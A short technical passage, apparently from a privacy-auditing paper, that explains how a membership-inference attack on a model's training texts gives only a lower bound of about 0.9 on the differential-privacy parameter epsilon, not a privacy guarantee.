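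Differential privacy with δ = 0 limits a tracer's true-positive rate to e^ε times its false-positive rate, so a weak attack can prove only a small lower bound on ε. Among the 1,000 top-ranked texts there were about 2.5 times as many members as non-members, so this part of the attack proves only that ε was at least 0.9. The training method had no privacy guarantee, and a better attack could raise that bound, so the result does not show that the model is about as private as one trained with ε = 1. A guarantee of ε = 1 would have held for every text and every attack, including attacks that nobody has tried yet.
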